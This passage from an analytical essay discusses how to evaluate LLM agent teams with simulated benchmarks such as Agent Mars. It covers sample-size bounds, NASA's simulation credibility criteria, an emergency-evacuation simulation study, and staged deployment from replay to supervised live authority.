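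To support its 95 per cent target, the water company would need 59 randomly drawn scenarios without a failure, or 93 with one failure. A 99 per cent target would take 299 scenarios without a failure. If each took a day to prepare, one engineer would need more than a year to prepare them all.

None of these bounds covers crises unlike those in the sample. If no flood in the past five years disabled the pumps and the control room together, 299 clean bursts provide no estimate of how the team would handle a flood that did. Wang also chose the 13 prompts by hand, so the 21 per cent bound applies only to an imagined population of similar prompts.

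### Applying NASA's criteria to Agent Mars

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) grew partly out of the findings of the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It includes two scales for rating how much depends on a simulation. One is for the consequences of a wrong decision, from negligible to catastrophic. The other is for the simulation's influence on the decision, from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the decision-maker has no other information.

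If someone chose the message routing for a real Mars base using only Agent Mars, the benchmark's influence on that decision would be rated 5, and a wrong choice could be catastrophic. A developer who used the same result to decide which setting to study next would risk little more than wasted time.

NASA also defines levels from 0 (insufficient evidence) to 4 for eleven factors. Five concern how developers built the simulation, and six concern a particular set of results. The table applies four of the eleven factors to Agent Mars. Assigning levels takes judgement, and another assessor might choose different ones.

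| Factor | Likely level | Reason | Needed for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 1 | The problem is clear, but Wang compares no results with measurements | Agreement with data from a similar system, such as a crewed test habitat on Earth |
| Input pedigree | 0 | The prompts give figures such as the leak rate without a source | Known sources for all significant figures |
| Uncertainty | 1 | Wang identifies network delay as a source of variation, but reports only averages | Numerical estimates for most sources of uncertainty |
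| Robustness | 2 | The toggles show the effect of a few settings | Tests of many more, including important ones such as the outage rate |

NASA advises against combining the levels because the factors are largely independent. Adding up the four levels here would hide the lack of validation behind the better result for robustness.

These criteria may be too strict for some research testbeds. According to a NASA handbook (2026), the standard may be less applicable when an AI tool isn't predicting how a real system will respond, with chatbots as a possible example. Agent Mars is a borderline case. Validation against a real base matters little if a researcher uses it only to study how simulated agents exchange messages, but the criteria become relevant if a reader takes its scores as a forecast of how a real team would perform.

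The handbook also lists what to report with a result, including missed acceptance criteria, violated assumptions, and any errors or warnings during the run. In the supply-chain games described earlier, such a report would have included the calls that failed because of the account limit. NASA adds that evaluators of AI models should use validation data independent of the training data.

### What made a simulation useful to emergency planners

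*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes 16 months of work with a university's emergency preparedness team. The agents simulated a crowd and the volunteers directing it. The study shows what persuaded five experienced planners to use such a simulation, but it provides no evidence on how well agents would run the response.

The first version had 100 agents spreading rumours online during a lockdown. The planners considered the subject important but doubted the simulation's value, because they had no reliable way to compare it with real conversations, some of which may take place in private channels. The project then switched to simulating an evacuation of the stadium during the annual graduation ceremony, an event the planners could watch.

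The next version, with 500 agents, left out aisles, volunteers and people with limited mobility. These omissions prompted the planners to explain details they hadn't mentioned in interviews. A version with 3,000 agents then showed crowds colliding well before they reached the exits. The planners used recordings of this version to train volunteers for the 2025 ceremony.

At that ceremony, the researchers found that more than half of the people present were relatives and friends. Students looking for their families caused the worst congestion, but the simulated crowd had contained only students. The researchers rebuilt the simulation with about 13,000 agents, including families. The planners agreed that the new version resembled a normal departure and were then willing to use it to explore emergencies.

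In a simulated storm, opening an extra exit cut the time to evacuate 80 per cent of the crowd by 23 per cent, while moving the volunteers made little difference. The university began a formal review of the exit, and the planners adopted two other proposals, new guidance for volunteers and separate procedures for different types of emergency. Proposals were harder to adopt when they depended on someone else's authority, as in a bomb threat, where the police take command.

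Li and colleagues describe this as trust that begins with a familiar event and extends to unfamiliar ones. That describes well how the planners came to accept the simulation, but acceptance is weaker evidence than a correct prediction. The comparison with reality used the same ceremony that had guided the redesign, so it wasn't the independent check that NASA recommends. Predicting the next year's departure before it happened would have been a better test, but even a correct prediction might not apply to an emergency, because people may behave differently when they're frightened. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe a real emergency or test whether the new procedures improved safety. They also worked with only one institution.

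A benchmark designer can still copy the approach. The water company could first simulate an ordinary pipe repair, show it to control-room staff and ask them what is missing. If the simulator gets the repair wrong, there is little reason to trust its results for a major burst.

### From replay to live authority

Even a well-designed simulation leaves a large gap between testing and full use. The company can narrow it in stages, each with a target the team must meet before moving to the next.

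In a replay, the team receives the alarms and calls from a past incident in their original order and timing. This keeps the delays, gaps and contradictions that scenario writers tend to remove. A replay can't show the consequences of a decision that the staff didn't make. If the agents close a valve that the staff left open, the rest of the record no longer shows what would happen next. The company can compare the agents' decisions with the staff's up to that point, but it needs a simulator to continue. The record also contains answers only to the questions that the staff asked.

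Next, the team can run beside the control-room staff, receiving live information and writing recommendations that nobody acts on. These incidents are new, so the agents can't have read about them in training, and nobody has selected them for being interesting. But the recommendations have no consequences, and the company can't learn how staff would use them. Letting the staff see the recommendations would partly solve this, but it would also influence their decisions and spoil the comparison. This stage is also slow, because with 50 serious bursts a year, collecting 59 takes about 14 months and collecting 299 takes six years.

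Joint exercises add people to the test. HSEEP describes several kinds of exercise, in order of increasing complexity. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario. A functional exercise runs in real time but usually only simulates the movement of crews and equipment, which actually move in a full-scale exercise. Controllers introduce events from a prepared list, and evaluators record what people do, compare it with the plan and look for the root cause of any difference. An improvement plan then assigns each correction to someone, with a deadline.

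Evaluators can also check whether staff understand the agents' messages, notice their mistakes and know who is in charge when staff and agents disagree. A full-scale exercise would reveal if a tanker the agents had requested had no driver. However, the participants know it's an exercise, and the agents may recognise this too. Exercises are also expensive, so the company will run too few to estimate a failure rate precisely.

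Once the team has limited live authority, its decisions have real consequences. The company could start with actions that are easy to reverse, such as sending a repair crew to inspect a leak, and require human approval before the team closes a valve that supplies a hospital. Suitable incidents should be assigned at random, because the company may pick easy ones if it chooses them itself. A member of staff must be able to take over immediately, and the company should decide beforehand which events will end the trial.

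Good results at this stage still come from a supervised team that never makes the hardest decisions alone. Staff may also check the team's work less carefully after months without trouble. Each extension of the team's authority therefore needs its own evidence, and the team should return to an earlier stage if its underlying model is replaced.

As the company collects results from its own network, the simulation's influence rating on NASA's scale can fall. At level 1, the decision rests mainly on ample tests of the real system in its real environment. Rare disasters may never produce that much data, so decisions about them will still depend heavily on simulations and exercises.

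### When a cheap scripted test is enough

Many uses of a benchmark, such as rehearsal, don't need this much evidence. Agent Mars resembles a tabletop exercise, which organisations use to clarify roles and find gaps in their plans. Wang suggests that trainees could review and annotate its transcripts, which show who is responsible for each part of the base. A transcript with a mistake might be especially useful, as long as an instructor notices it.

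Scripted tests are also useful for checking whether a change has broken something that used to work. A developer can run all 13 Agent Mars prompts once in about 16 minutes, at about 75 seconds a run. Fixed wording helps here because it makes the old and new versions easier to compare. A single run of each prompt will catch only obvious damage, so important changes need more runs.

Wang's voting procedure shows why such checks should cover every scenario. With voting on, failures fell in the emergency-response scenario but rose in daily operations from an average of 0.05 per run to 0.30, or from one failure in 20 runs to six. If the true rates were equal, a split that uneven would happen about one time in eight. The increase is a good reason to read the failed runs before leaving the procedure on, though it doesn't prove harm.

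Searching for failures doesn't require a representative sample, since one genuine failure shows that the team can fail in that way. If a team fails a scenario once in ten runs, 20 runs have an 88 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. If it fails once in a hundred runs, the chance is only 18 per cent, so finding rare failures takes many runs, and it helps if each is inexpensive. Testers can choose the most difficult cases, such as contradictory alarms or a leader who stops replying, but then the share of failed runs no longer estimates how often the team would fail in normal use.

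The search can find only failures that somebody or something detects. In Agent Mars, for example, an energy budget that would drain the battery would go unnoticed unless an engineer read the budget or a developer added a battery to the simulator.
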